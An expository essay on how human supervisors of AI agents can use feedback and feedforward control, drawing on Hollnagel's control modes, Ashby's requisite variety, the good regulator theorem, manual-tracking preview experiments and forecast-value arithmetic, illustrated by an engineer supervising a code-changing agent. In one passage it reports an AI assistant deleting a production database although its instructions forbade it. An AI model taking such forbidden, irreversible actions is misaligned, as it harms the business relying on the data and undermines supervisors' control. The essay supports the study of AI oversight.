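# Feedforward control and the predictability of AI agents to their human supervisors

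## Feedback, feedforward and the supervisor of an AI agent

Feedback control corrects a process after a deviation appears. Feedforward control, which some writers call anticipatory control, acts on a forecast of a deviation before it occurs. A driver uses feedback when steering back after drifting out of the lane, and feedforward when slowing down before a bend. Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators use these terms, which also apply to the newer job of supervising an AI agent. Such an agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and takes in the result. A supervisor can correct the agent after a mistake or prepare for what it will probably do. To prepare, the supervisor has to be able to predict the agent's behavior early enough for the prediction to be useful.

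Suppose a company lets an agent change its live software, the programs its customers are using. The agent makes 200 changes a week, and one engineer supervises it. Over a forty-hour week, that averages one change every twelve minutes, so she can glance at most of them and study a few.

On Tuesday afternoon an alarm sounds because card payments are failing. The engineer finds that the agent altered the payment service ten minutes earlier. She reverses the change, and payments go through again. This is feedback, and it doesn't require her to know beforehand what the agent will do, or even why it did it. She needs only an alarm that works and a change she can undo, but the customers whose payments failed in those ten minutes have already been harmed.

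On Thursday she reads a new task in the agent's queue, which is to let customers pay in Swiss francs. She expects the agent to change the payment service, so she holds the task until four in the morning, when few customers are buying, and puts a colleague on call. This is feedforward, because she acts on a prediction before anything has gone wrong. Perhaps nothing would have gone wrong anyway. If the agent edits only a list of currencies on a web page, the company has waited half a day unnecessarily. If the agent instead changes the payment service during a task called "tidy up the help pages", she has taken precautions for the wrong task and is back to waiting for the alarm.

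However skilled the engineer is, feedback cannot help her undo some kinds of harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live store of a business's data, although its instructions forbade this. Even a supervisor who hears of such a deletion promptly cannot reverse it without a copy of the data. But nobody can forecast everything either, and people in control use both feedback and feedforward. Hollnagel (2024), whose theory of control shapes much of this field, says control requires the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) describes how airliner crews anticipate and react at the same time, in several layers. A crew adjusts its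 speed from moment to moment while also planning to slow down further ahead. The engineer may likewise be reversing one change while she holds back another.

### Agents, runs and supervisors

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as a system that repeats three steps: it plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the available tools, and observes the outcome. They do not count a language model that answers one question and stops as an agent, because it has no such loop. The software around the model, called a harness, turns the model's output into actions and the results back into input. A scaffold supplies the tools, and sometimes a memory. The harness may also contain approval checkpoints, where the agent halts until a person agrees. When Reid and colleagues write that an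 agent "plans", they mean that it produces output that people would associate with planning if it came from a human. They do not claim that anything like human thought produces it.

A run is one execution of a task, from instruction to end, and a trajectory is the ordered sequence of actions within a run. For the Swiss francs task, the agent might search the code, read four files, edit the payment service, run the tests and release. Another run might take these actions in a different order, or succeed without editing the payment service. The engineer's alarm responds to the result of a run, whatever the trajectory. Her scheduling depends on one action in the trajectory, the edit to the payment service, which she has to foresee before the run begins.

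The supervisor is the person who sets the agent's task, watches it work and can redirect or stop it. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey, describes supervision as overseeing, monitoring and guiding an agent, and contrasts it with delegation, where the instructions come at the start. The supervisor it describes sets alert thresholds and corrects deviations when they occur, which is almost entirely feedback. The engineer's decision about the Swiss francs doesn't fit well as either supervision or delegation. She gives her instruction in advance, as a delegator would, but she bases it on what she expects from this agent on this task, and she can still change it while the agent works.

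### The joint cognitive system

The alarm, the release schedule, the checkpoints in the harness and the agent all help the engineer keep payments working. In their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed studying such a combination of people and tools as a single unit. According to *Cognitive systems*, a review of the book by Bade (2008), they call a system cognitive if it can change its behaviour in the light of experience to reach "anti-entropic ends", roughly, keeping order where things would otherwise drift into disorder. Baxter (2011), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, explains that a person alone is a cognitive system but not a joint one, while a person using an artefact is a joint cognitive system, and so are two people together. The engineer and her monitoring screen therefore already formed a joint cognitive system before the company had an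 agent.

Hollnagel and Woods define a joint system by what it does, not by its parts. In the engineer's case, its functions include noticing failures, choosing the hour of a release and stopping a bad change, and any of these can move between the engineer, the model, the harness and the alarms. For example, the engineer can hold payment tasks back by hand, or the company can add a harness rule that holds every change to the payment service until four in the morning. With that rule, the joint system anticipates even on a day when the engineer forecasts nothing. Baxter explains that the system's boundary also depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to keep payments working, the system includes the engineer, the agent, the alarm and the colleague on call. If the purpose is to release a new product by Christmas, the system also includes the managers who fill the agent's queue.

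According to Baxter, researchers in this field mostly study joint systems with at least one of three features: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable, or the process moves at its own pace and limits the time available. The engineer's case has all three.

Later writers have applied the idea to AI. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) uses a framework, proposed by Xu in 2022, that treats a human and an AI system as two cognitive agents who collaborate under the human's lead. Hollnagel and Woods had replaced interaction with co-agency, but a framework that starts with two partners makes interaction central again. Hollnagel and Woods's version seems more useful for supervision, because it lets us ask who or what is looking ahead without first deciding whether a language model is a partner.

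A joint system's good performance can hide for months that the person in it understands less and less of the work. Hollnagel and Woods saw this risk and, as Bade explains, distinguished between an artefact that amplifies what its operator does and one that interprets the process for her. With an interpreter, everything she learns about the process comes through the machine, and her knowledge may become shallow. An AI agent is an amplifier for an engineer who reads the payment code and uses the agent to search it faster. If she knows the payment service only from the agent's summaries, the agent is an interpreter, and her forecasts can hardly be better than those summaries.

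### Four control modes

Hollnagel distinguished four control modes, or ways of being in control, and ordered them from most to least planned. The table combines Hollnagel and Woods's version, as reproduced in *How to assess team performance in terms of control* (Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson, 2012), with the fuller descriptions in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* (Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues).

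| Control mode | How far ahead the person looks | Goals held at once | Time, as the person feels it | What prompts the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Long term, to higher-level goals | Several | Abundant | Models and predictions |
| Tactical | Short term, as far as known rules and procedures reach | Several, within limits | Adequate | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | Hardly beyond the present event | One or two, which compete | Just adequate | Habit, or whatever stands out, such as an alarm |
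| Scrambled | Not at all | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Inadequate | Chance |

In strategic mode the engineer goes through next month's tasks, sees that three of them will probably touch payments in the week of the autumn sale, and reschedules two of them. In tactical mode she follows a rule she trusts, which is that payment changes go out at night with a colleague on call. In opportunistic mode she reacts to alarms as they appear. When she gets a warning for the checkout page, she reverses the latest change because that usually helps, then turns to the next warning. In scrambled mode six alarms are sounding and she reverses changes more or less at random, including some harmless ones.

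The order does not rank the modes by merit. Lindbom and colleagues note that Hollnagel and Woods prefer none of them in general, because the right degree of control depends on the situation, and people move between modes as it changes. Stanton and colleagues add that an operator may deliberately act opportunistically to try out solutions to a fault that nobody has met before. Observers can tell the modes apart fairly well. When Stanton and colleagues had teams run a simulated gas network, one researcher assigned a mode to each minute of the recordings. A colleague independently coded three of the 24 tapes, and the two codings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.79). But Lindbom and colleagues classed a person's goals, available plans and sense of time as things an observer cannot see, and gave their teams a questionnaire as well.

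The strategic and tactical modes both depend on anticipation. The strategic mode does so by definition, since a person in it chooses by predictions. In the tactical mode, a person needs a forecast to apply the procedure. The rule "Payment changes go out at night" helps the engineer only if she can tell, before a task starts, whether it is a payment change. If any task may lead the agent into the payment service, she can't know when to apply the rule, even though it is sound. The opportunistic mode requires only an alarm and a habit, and the scrambled mode requires neither.

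Anticipation also gives a person more time, which Stanton and colleagues describe as a main determinant of the degree of control. On Thursday morning the engineer knew about a change that would go live on Friday at four, so she had most of a day to arrange things. On Tuesday she had only until the customers lost patience. Lindbom and colleagues note that being short of time also makes it harder to predict.

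Stanton and colleagues describe an older conception of the control-room operator's job, operation by exception, in which operators step in only when the alarm system calls them. They contrast this with Zwaga and Hoonhout's proposal that good operators manage through awareness, actively extracting information from their surroundings. A company that gives its engineer alarms but no view of the agent's queue makes her operate by exception, which puts her in the opportunistic mode most of the time.

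### Predictability, reliability, transparency and trust

Predictability is how well a given supervisor can forecast a given feature of the agent's behaviour over a given time ahead, so it depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. After a year with the agent, the engineer may know which services it will touch tomorrow, while her holiday replacement does not. Neither can forecast the exact lines of code, and neither needs to. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) observes the same of human teams, whose members become predictable to one another through shared knowledge and long practice. Organisations with high staff turnover, it notes, make up for the missing experience with fixed procedures. It also argues that where people's work is closely intertwined, nobody can plan their own actions without accurately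 predicting what the others will do.

Reliability differs from predictability. Reid and colleagues define reliability as the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials, and a system can fail at that in a perfectly predictable way. Two agents might each get ten of their 200 weekly changes wrong. One agent's errors all fall among the twenty changes a week that alter the structure of the database, while the other's fall anywhere. The engineer who supervises the first agent can catch all ten errors by checking those twenty changes. With the second, she can check twenty changes at random and will catch one error on average. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an accuracy figure cannot distinguish these cases, and one of their measures illustrates this. They run each task several times, take the success rate p, and score the consistency of the outcome as (2p − 1)². An agent scores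 1 whether it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent may also be reliable but unpredictable, completing every task by a route that nobody could have guessed.

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for one component of reliability, how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. This is useful to the engineer but narrower than what she needs. The agents rated their confidence after finishing a task, so the rating can help her decide which finished changes to inspect before release, but it comes too late to help her choose what time to start the agent. It also covers only whether the work succeeded, not what the agent touched along the way.

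Transparency means that the supervisor can see what the agent is doing and has done, but she may still be unable to predict what it will do next. For example, a screen that lists each file as the agent opens it doesn't show an engineer which file it will open next. Klein and colleagues cite the flight management systems of airliners, which in some situations left professional pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They recommend that the machine display its targets, intentions and upcoming actions. This kind of transparency helps because it concerns the future, while more data of other kinds may not help. Hollnagel and Woods, as quoted by Bade, counted the belief that more information automatically leads to better decisions among the most unfortunate mistakes of the information society. Prediction also doesn't always require transparency, since someone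 who knows nothing about how a lift works can say where it will stop.

Trust is an attitude of the supervisor, and it may or may not follow the agent's record. Klein and colleagues found people quick to hand tasks to simple, deterministic mechanisms and reluctant to trust complex agents to the same degree. Ironically, they add, making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable. Supervisors can also trust an agent more than they can predict it, and Woltjer and colleagues list over-trust among the long-documented problems of automated cockpits. The engineer may trust her agent because it comes from a well-known company, or because she can reverse whatever it does, and still be unable to say what it will do on Wednesday. She may also distrust it and predict it well, if it mishandles dates every time. Whether or not she trusts it, she can test her predictions by writing down on Monday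 which of the week's tasks will reach the payment service and comparing the list with the log on Friday.

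## What feedforward control requires

Four things let the engineer act ahead of the agent on Thursday. She had a model of the process, meaning any knowledge that connects what she can see now with what will happen later. In this case, she knew that tasks about money usually lead the agent into the payment service. She had a forecast, which she made by applying that model to the Swiss francs task. She had enough lead time, which is the time between a forecast and when the predicted event would cause harm. She also had an action that works, because a fault at four in the morning reaches few customers.

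Feedforward fails if any of the four requirements is missing. A colleague who started yesterday can read the same queue with the same day's notice and not connect Swiss francs with the payment service. If the engineer opens the queue at five to four in the morning, her forecast is just as good, but she can't get anyone on call in time. Releasing at night also doesn't help with some faults. If the agent's change rounds the exchange rate wrongly, the shop will still be overcharging people at noon.

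The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby distinguished feedback from feedforward by where the controller gets its information. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) calls feedback error-controlled regulation and feedforward cause-controlled regulation, and illustrates both with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This is feedback, because the blood has to cool before the cow responds. But if an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and blows ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature there rises without falling first. The nervous system has already sensed the cold at the skin, and the response to cooled blood is only a reserve.

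Conant and Ashby thought error control was clearly inferior to cause control, because error control always leaves some variation, while cause control could in principle leave none. But the cow has an advantage over the engineer, because icy air always threatens to cool the cow, while a task about Swiss francs may or may not take the agent into the payment service.

### What an imperfect forecast is worth

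Suppose the agent tests its changes on rented servers, which the engineer orders by the hour. It needs fifty servers an hour on average, with a standard deviation of ten. If she always orders fifty, the deviation each hour is the difference between fifty and the number the agent needs. The variance, which is the average of the squared deviations, is 100.

Now she reads the queue and forecasts each hour's deviation. Call the real deviation d and her forecast f, and let both average zero in the long run. Their correlation r is 0 if the forecast has no linear relation to what happens, and 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in proportion. She adds b × f servers to the usual fifty, where b is a multiplier she can choose. The variance that remains is

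σ_d² − 2b·r·σ_d·σ_f + b²·σ_f²

where σ_d and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real deviation and of the forecast. The best choice is b = r·σ_d/σ_f, which leaves (1 − r²)·σ_d². The best linear use of a forecast therefore leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance. With r = 0.5 that share is 75%, and with r = 0.9 it is 19%. In servers, the typical miss falls from 10 to 8.7 in the first case and to 4.4 in the second. She would need a correlation of about 0.87 to halve it.

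The multiplier matters as much as the forecast. If she orders exactly what she forecasts (b = 1), the remaining deviation is her forecast error, and she does harm if that error is larger than the original deviation. When her forecasts vary as widely as the real deviations, acting on them in full leaves a share 2(1 − r) of the original variance, so a forecast with r = 0.5 gains her nothing and a weaker one makes matters worse.

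| Correlation of forecast and deviation | Variance left, best multiplier | Variance left, acting in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 140% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 20% |

With r = 0.5 and a forecast of ten extra servers, she should order five. To estimate r, she needs a record of her past forecasts and what followed. A supervisor who is new to an agent has no such record, and acting boldly on first impressions may be worse than doing nothing.

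The same arithmetic applies to feedback, since a measurement of the recent past serves as a forecast of the present. Suppose the engineer orders servers based on the deviation she sees now, they arrive an hour later, and the deviation's correlation with itself is multiplied by 0.9 for each hour that passes. Feedback one hour late then works like a forecast with r = 0.9 and leaves 19% of the variance. If delivery takes five hours, r is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and 65% remains. At seven hours the correlation drops below one half, and an engineer who corrects in full makes the mismatch larger than if she had left the order alone.

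Prompt feedback is therefore hard to beat. Her queue forecast, with r = 0.5, does better than feedback only when feedback comes seven or more hours late. If the part of the deviation that her forecast misses persists from hour to hour in the same way, using both leaves 14% of the original variance with a one-hour feedback delay and 49% with a five-hour delay, compared with 19% and 65% for feedback alone.

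All this assumes that deviations last. When a burst of failed payments ends by itself within a minute, past failures don't help predict current ones, and feedback prevents none of the harm. The arithmetic also assumes that the supervisor can make partial corrections, which is possible when she sets the size of a server order but not when she decides whether to hold a release.

### Enough different responses

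Servers are a matter of too many or too few, but most of what an agent can get wrong differs in kind, and the supervisor needs a suitable response for each kind. Ashby captured this in the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of distinguishable states that something can take, and it is convenient to count it in powers of two. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica, has this formula for it:

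V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) the variety that remains in whatever the regulator protects. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. The law holds because a regulator that responds the same way to two different disturbances gets two different results, and at most one of them can be the intended one. The law applies to both feedback and feedforward control.

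If the agent can cause sixteen kinds of trouble with payments (2⁴) and the engineer has four distinct responses (2²), at least four different results (2²) remain. If the checkout page automatically retries failed payments, and this halves the number of kinds of trouble that reach customers, K is 1 and at least two results remain.

An agent that writes software can go wrong in thousands of ways, and an engineer can respond to many of them with a single command that reverses the change. The command does something different each time because it restores whichever version came before. The saved versions therefore supply the variety of responses that the law of requisite variety demands and the engineer lacks. If the agent deletes a database that has no saved copy, she has no way to tell which of countless possible databases to rebuild. Somebody has to make the copy before the deletion, so even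 this very effective kind of feedback depends on earlier feedforward.

In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby connected his law with Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove. By this reasoning, a supervisor's understanding helps only to the extent that she can pass it on to the process. An engineer who can only approve or reject each change has two responses, however well she knows the payment code. She has many more if she can also edit the change, delay it or rewrite the instruction.

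Hollnagel explains the law by saying that a regulator loses control when something happens that it can't recognise or can't respond to. In feedforward control, someone has to imagine the event before it happens. Hollnagel calls the ability to picture the key aspects of the future one plans for "requisite imagination", a term he takes from Adamski and Westrum. Designing the governor that James Watt put on his steam engines in 1788 took very little of it, because a steam engine is strictly deterministic. People who write procedures for complex work have to draw on past events and whatever else they can imagine, and Hollnagel thinks both fall far short of what may happen over a system's remaining life.

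### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby went further than the law of requisite variety, claiming in the title of their paper that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. If that were true without conditions, the engineer would need a model of an agent to supervise it well.

In their set-up, the system has a state s, the regulator takes an action r (r here is not a correlation), and s and r together determine an outcome z. An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the possible outcomes become more equally likely.

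The proof concerns a regulator that sometimes takes different actions in the same state. Suppose the engineer sometimes holds payment changes until night and sometimes releases them at noon, and the two choices have different outcomes. She can always lower the entropy by shifting some probability to whichever choice makes the two outcomes more unequal in frequency. So a regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes is not optimal. If the two actions have the same outcome, she can drop one without changing the entropy. Doing this for every state leaves her with a table that gives one action for each: for a payment change, wait until night; for a change to the database structure, make a copy first; for a change to the help pages, release at once. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because it maps each of the system's states to an action in this way.

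Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their title suggests. It covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and they acknowledge that others can do equally well without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the theorem shows only that some good regulators are models. A mapping may also send every state to the same action, so if holding everything until night were optimal, the engineer's "model" would contain a single entry and no knowledge of the agent. Low entropy means only that outcomes are uniform, so a payment service that fails every time has an entropy of zero. Finally, the regulator in the proof responds to the system's current state, so the proof does not show that a good regulator must predict anything.

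Later work repairs some of this. The original proof assumes that state and action fix the outcome, but *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows the outcome to depend on chance, as it would for an engineer whose precautions sometimes fail. Virgo and colleagues prove a new theorem that treats the regulator and its surroundings as one coupled system with a set of acceptable states, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees for a thermostat. A regulator is good if there are starting points from which the coupled system never leaves that set. Whenever this holds, an outside observer can consistently describe the regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as its sensors respond.

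The drawback of this generality is that the observer supplies the beliefs, which may be trivial. For a very simple device they might amount to "the room is somewhere in the acceptable range". Virgo and colleagues use this to account for the many simulated creatures and simple robots that do their tasks without an apparent model. Their result also covers only deterministic systems, and they write that its extension to systems involving chance is not obvious.

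So neither theorem establishes that a supervisor must know how her agent works. She can use feedback with very little knowledge, as the engineer did on Tuesday with an alarm and a way to undo. Feedforward does require a model, but for a simpler reason than Conant and Ashby's proof. The supervisor has to predict what has not yet happened from what she can observe now, and whatever she uses to do that is a model, even if it is only a rule of thumb about tasks with "currency" in the title.

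### Why foresight never suffices alone

In *The Control of Unpredictable Systems* (2002), Björn Johansson, Erik Hollnagel and Åsa Granlund start from the law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the process it controls. They argue that feedforward control is therefore possible only if the regulator has perfect knowledge of all the disturbances and outside influences that may occur. Nobody has such knowledge, so operators always have to adjust their procedures or fill gaps in them.

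This is true only when feedforward is used alone. A forecast with a correlation of 0.9 is far from perfect, but it removes four fifths of the variance, and feedback can deal with much of the rest. Feedback also requires some advance knowledge. Johansson and colleagues point out that people can detect only deviations they know to be possible, and in practice mostly those they expect. For example, an alarm for failed payments won't go off if the agent's change charges every customer twice, because all the payments succeed.

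Their other objection to perfect feedforward comes from Weinberg and Weinberg (1979), who called it the fundamental regulator paradox. A regulator's task is to remove variation, but variation is its ultimate source of information about how well it is doing, so the better it works, the less information it gets. After six months of holding payment changes until four in the morning, with a colleague on call and no serious failures, the engineer can't tell whether her precautions prevented ten disasters or none. The company therefore can't use her clean record to decide whether it still needs the night releases.

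The paradox affects some of her forecasts more than others. She can still check whether a task reached the payment service, because delaying the task doesn't change which files the agent edits. But she loses the evidence on whether a change would have caused trouble in the daytime, and she can recover some of it only by letting a few changes through unprotected. Johansson and colleagues mention a related difficulty. When a process also changes by itself, operators often can't judge whether a change came from their own action.

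### Is an AI agent more like a power plant or a forest fire?

Johansson and colleagues distinguish constructed systems, such as power plants and factories, from natural ones, such as forest fires. Engineers design a constructed system for a specific purpose and build in ways to monitor and control it. They know its steady state, the condition in which it should remain, and put this knowledge into alarms, physical limits and procedures. Operators usually have years to get to know the system.

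Nobody designs a forest fire, so the commander has to find sensors where she can. She has little time to learn about this particular fire, so she relies on what the crews already know. If the wind turns, her goal may also change from putting the fire out to getting people out of its way. She therefore has a greater need to predict than the plant operator does, but worse information to predict from.

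Johansson and colleagues describe a large Swedish forest fire that spread so fast that commanders lost contact with their brigades. The crews acted on their own local assumptions, some found themselves surrounded by fire, and volunteers and professionals misunderstood each other. Nobody was seriously injured. Johansson and colleagues blame the fire's unpredictability, poor communication, and the lack of a shared idea of what the crews were trying to achieve.

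An AI agent has features of both kinds. The harness, the tools and the approval checkpoints are constructed. The harness can record every file the agent opens and every command it runs, which is far better coverage than any fire commander has. The supervisor can also stop the agent, give it new instructions or try it on a copy of the system first. But developers train a language model on data instead of writing out its behaviour step by step, so the supervisor has no engineering drawing that shows what it will do with a currency task. The supervisor also has little time to get to know the model if the company replaces it every few months.

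The closest match is a hybrid case that Johansson and colleagues mention, the radio network behind mobile phones. Engineers design it from radio theory they understand, but so many natural factors affect the working network that its behaviour is often undesired and hard to predict. At one telecom operator, Granlund found that the teams for construction, fault handling, tuning and planning kept exchanging information about how the network had behaved and what they had done to it. From this they built up a picture of its possible and desirable behaviour, which they used in tuning and in answering alarms. If the comparison holds, an agent's supervisors would have to gather their own record of what the agent does, as the radio engineers did, because they shouldn't expect a complete specification to forecast from.

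Unlike a radio network, an agent regularly receives new tasks in ordinary English, so the supervisor's wording partly determines how well she can predict what it will do.

### How far ahead people can use what they see

Researchers have directly measured how much foresight people can use when steering by hand, a much simpler job than supervision. A person tries to keep a marker on a target that wanders from side to side on a screen, using a wheel or a stick. The researchers may add preview, which is information about the future course of a process. In these tasks, the preview is a line above the target that shows the path it is about to take, like the road ahead of a car.

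Rabiee, Mousavi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior*, gave this task to 44 people aged 18 to 35, in four groups of eleven. One group saw only the target's present position, and the others saw 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds of its future path. Each person did 40 one-minute trials over a week. The target followed a different path on every trial, so nobody could memorise it, but all four groups had the same 40 paths. The table converts the errors to centimetres on the screen. The errors and delays exclude trials in which the marker left the screen.

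| Preview | Mean error, last five trials | Trials in which the marker left the screen (of 440) | Delay of the anticipatory response, last five trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 cm | 68 | 253 ms |
| 0.5 s | 2.9 cm | 47 | 209 ms |
| 1 s | 2.4 cm | 18 | 23 ms |
| 1.5 s | 2.5 cm | 53 | 63 ms |

With practice, the people without preview reduced their mean error from about 6 cm in the first five trials to 5.1 cm in the last five. But someone who never touched the wheel would have had an error of at least 5.2 cm, so even after a week they did little better than doing nothing. All three groups with preview did clearly better than the group without it. The differences among those three groups were not statistically significant, so the slightly worse result at 1.5 seconds is weak evidence that people can have too much preview.

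Rabiee and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to each person's steering to separate the response to the visible error (feedback) from the response to the target's path (feedforward). The feedback delay was between 266 and 294 milliseconds in every group and showed no trend over the week, so people with preview improved by anticipating rather than by reacting faster. They learned an approximation of the system's inverse dynamics, which let them work backwards from where the marker should go to how to turn the wheel. The group without preview never learned this. Feedforward control by hand therefore requires a model good enough to work backwards from, and enough warning to use it.

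In *Effects of Preview Time on Human Control Behavior in Rate Tracking Tasks*, Van der El, Barendswaard and colleagues (2016) tested when more preview stops helping people track a target. Six men used a side-stick to control the speed of a marker and keep it on the target, and they saw between 0 and 1 second of the target's path ahead. Their tracking improved as preview increased to half a second, then levelled off. Researchers call this point the critical preview time.

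How much preview people use depends on what they are steering. *Effects of Preview Time in Manual Tracking Tasks* (van der El, Padmos and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with eight men, eight preview times from 0 to 2 seconds, and two kinds of control. The stick set the marker's speed in one kind and its acceleration in the other, which made the marker respond more sluggishly, as a heavy vehicle does. Up to a critical preview time, people used the farthest point they could see. Beyond it, most stopped looking further ahead, although some needed a good deal more preview before they did so. Before the experiment, a mathematical model of a human controller predicted critical times of 0.6 seconds for speed control and 1.15 seconds for acceleration control. The measured values were 0.5 to 0.75 seconds and 1 to 1.66 seconds. According to the paper, these values aren't universal, since they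 also depend on how strongly a person corrects errors.

People can also anticipate without preview if the target is regular enough. Drop (2016), in *Control-Theoretic Models of Feedforward in Manual Control*, asked people to rate how predictable different targets seemed and estimated their responses from recordings. People put more weight on feedforward for targets they rated as more predictable. For the most predictable ones, the delay of their feedforward response was close to zero, so they were following where the target was about to be. Drop expects people to rely on feedback alone only when the target and disturbances are both unpredictable and they can see nothing but the error. He considers such tasks extremely rare in the real world, yet almost all earlier models of human steering described people as pure feedback controllers.

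These findings hold up well within steering. Van der El (2018), in *How humans use preview information in manual control*, found that a single model captured what people did in tasks from following a line on a screen to driving a car through realistic curves. The findings are much weaker evidence about supervising an AI agent. The samples were small, the two preview-time experiments used only men, and everything happened within two seconds, while the engineer's forecasts reach hours or days ahead. The preview on the screen also always matched the path the target went on to take, whereas a queue entry or an agent's announced plan may turn out to be false.

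A deeper difference is in what was uncertain. The people at the wheel didn't know where the target would go, but they could learn how the marker moved because it obeyed the same law on every trial. A supervisor knows her target well enough (working payments), but the agent she steers may do something unexpected. The agent's surprises are closer to what Van der El and colleagues call disturbances, which are unpredictable pushes on the marker. Both of their experiments included disturbances, and preview of the target hardly reduced the errors they caused. By analogy, a perfect view of the agent's queue would help the engineer prepare for the tasks in it but would do little about an action unrelated to them.

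The relation between preview and response speed does seem to carry over. People steering the sluggish marker were able to use about twice as much preview as those steering the quick one, because their actions took longer to have an effect. If the engineer's slowest useful precaution is to find a colleague for the night, which takes three hours, a forecast ten minutes ahead is too late, and a forecast three weeks ahead may add little to one that arrives the day before.

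## How much predictability a supervisor needs

An agent is predictable enough when forecasts of its behaviour improve its supervisor's decisions, so how good the forecasts must be depends on the decision. For the Swiss francs task, the engineer needed several hours' notice but little detail, and an occasional wrong guess would have done little harm. Four quantities describe what a supervisor needs: lead time, level of detail, accuracy, and coverage, which is the share of all harmful events that her forecasts deal with.

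### Lead time and detail

The lead time has to be at least as long as it takes to notice the forecast, judge it, act, and wait for the action to take effect. If the engineer reads the queue every two hours, she may not see a new task for two hours. She then needs perhaps 15 minutes to judge it and three hours to find a colleague, who spends 30 minutes preparing. A forecast made less than 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead may therefore come too late for this precaution.

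Other precautions need much less. At an approval checkpoint she can take as long as she likes, though this delays the work. If she only watches the agent's commands scroll past, she gets too little warning to stop one that deletes a table in two seconds. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues argue in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) that an agent choosing whether to act, ask or hand over control should allow for slow human responses and for actions already under way.

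A supervisor can forecast a single action, a step in the work, an outcome, or only a limit that the agent will not cross. Each kind of forecast is enough for some decisions.

| Decision | Lead time | Detail that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Plan staffing around the autumn sale | Weeks | Roughly how many changes will touch payments |
| Tell the sales team that francs will work on Friday | Days | The outcome |
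| Leave the agent running unattended | A night | A limit, such as "it will not alter customer records" |
| Put a colleague on call for one task | About six hours | A step: whether this task will change the payment service |
| Approve a database command | As long as she needs to read it | The exact action |

Strategic control covers long periods, so it can work with coarse forecasts. Suppose one change in ten touches the payment service, and the engineer can't predict which ones. She can still expect 20 such changes a week, with a standard deviation of about 4, and in roughly 70% of weeks there will be between 16 and 24. Over four weeks she expects 80, and the standard deviation falls from 21% of the expected number to 11%, which is precise enough to plan a month's staffing.

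For tonight's task, she can infer from the same knowledge only that there is a 10% chance it will touch payments, which isn't enough for her to decide whether to call a colleague. Tactical control requires her to tell one task from another, though only a day ahead. The strategic forecast can also fail, because errors average out only if they are independent. If the company replaces the model or starts a large payments project, the numbers for every week shift together.

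### What a forecast is worth in money

The engineer can use a simple calculation that weather forecasters have long used to decide when a forecast is worth acting on. Suppose 2% of the agent's 200 weekly changes do damage, at $5,000 each. Suppose also that holding a change for review costs $100 and that the review always catches the fault. If a change has probability p of being bad, releasing it unreviewed costs p × $5,000 on average, so a review is worth its cost when p is above 2%. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives the general rule that a precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it prevents.

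Without forecasts, the engineer can either hold no changes or hold all 200. If she holds none, four bad ones get through each week and cost $20,000. Reviewing all 200 also costs $20,000.

Suppose she has a forecast that flags 80% of the bad changes (its hit rate) and 10% of the good ones (its false-alarm rate). In an average week it flags 3.2 of the 4 bad changes and 19.6 of the 196 good ones. Reviewing these 22.8 changes costs $2,280, and the 0.8 bad changes it misses cost $4,000. The total is $6,280, less than a third of what either policy costs.

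Reviewing a flagged change is worthwhile even though only 14% of the alarms are right. A change with a 14% chance of doing $5,000 of damage has an expected loss of about $700, and reviewing it costs $100. An engineer who judged the forecast only by the 14% figure might switch it off.

In this example the weekly cost is $20,000 − $19,600 × (H − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Raising H or lowering F by ten percentage points saves $1,960 a week.

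| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 14% | $6,280 |
| 95% | 40% | 5% | $9,220 |
| 80% | 30% | 5% | $10,200 |
| 50% | 1% | 51% | $10,396 |
| 50% | 10% | 9% | $12,160 |
| 10% | 10% | 2% | $20,000 |

The forecast whose alarms are right half the time is worse than the one whose alarms are right one time in twenty, because the first misses two bad changes a week. A forecast that flags the same share of good changes as bad ones is worthless, since the engineer might as well pick changes at random.

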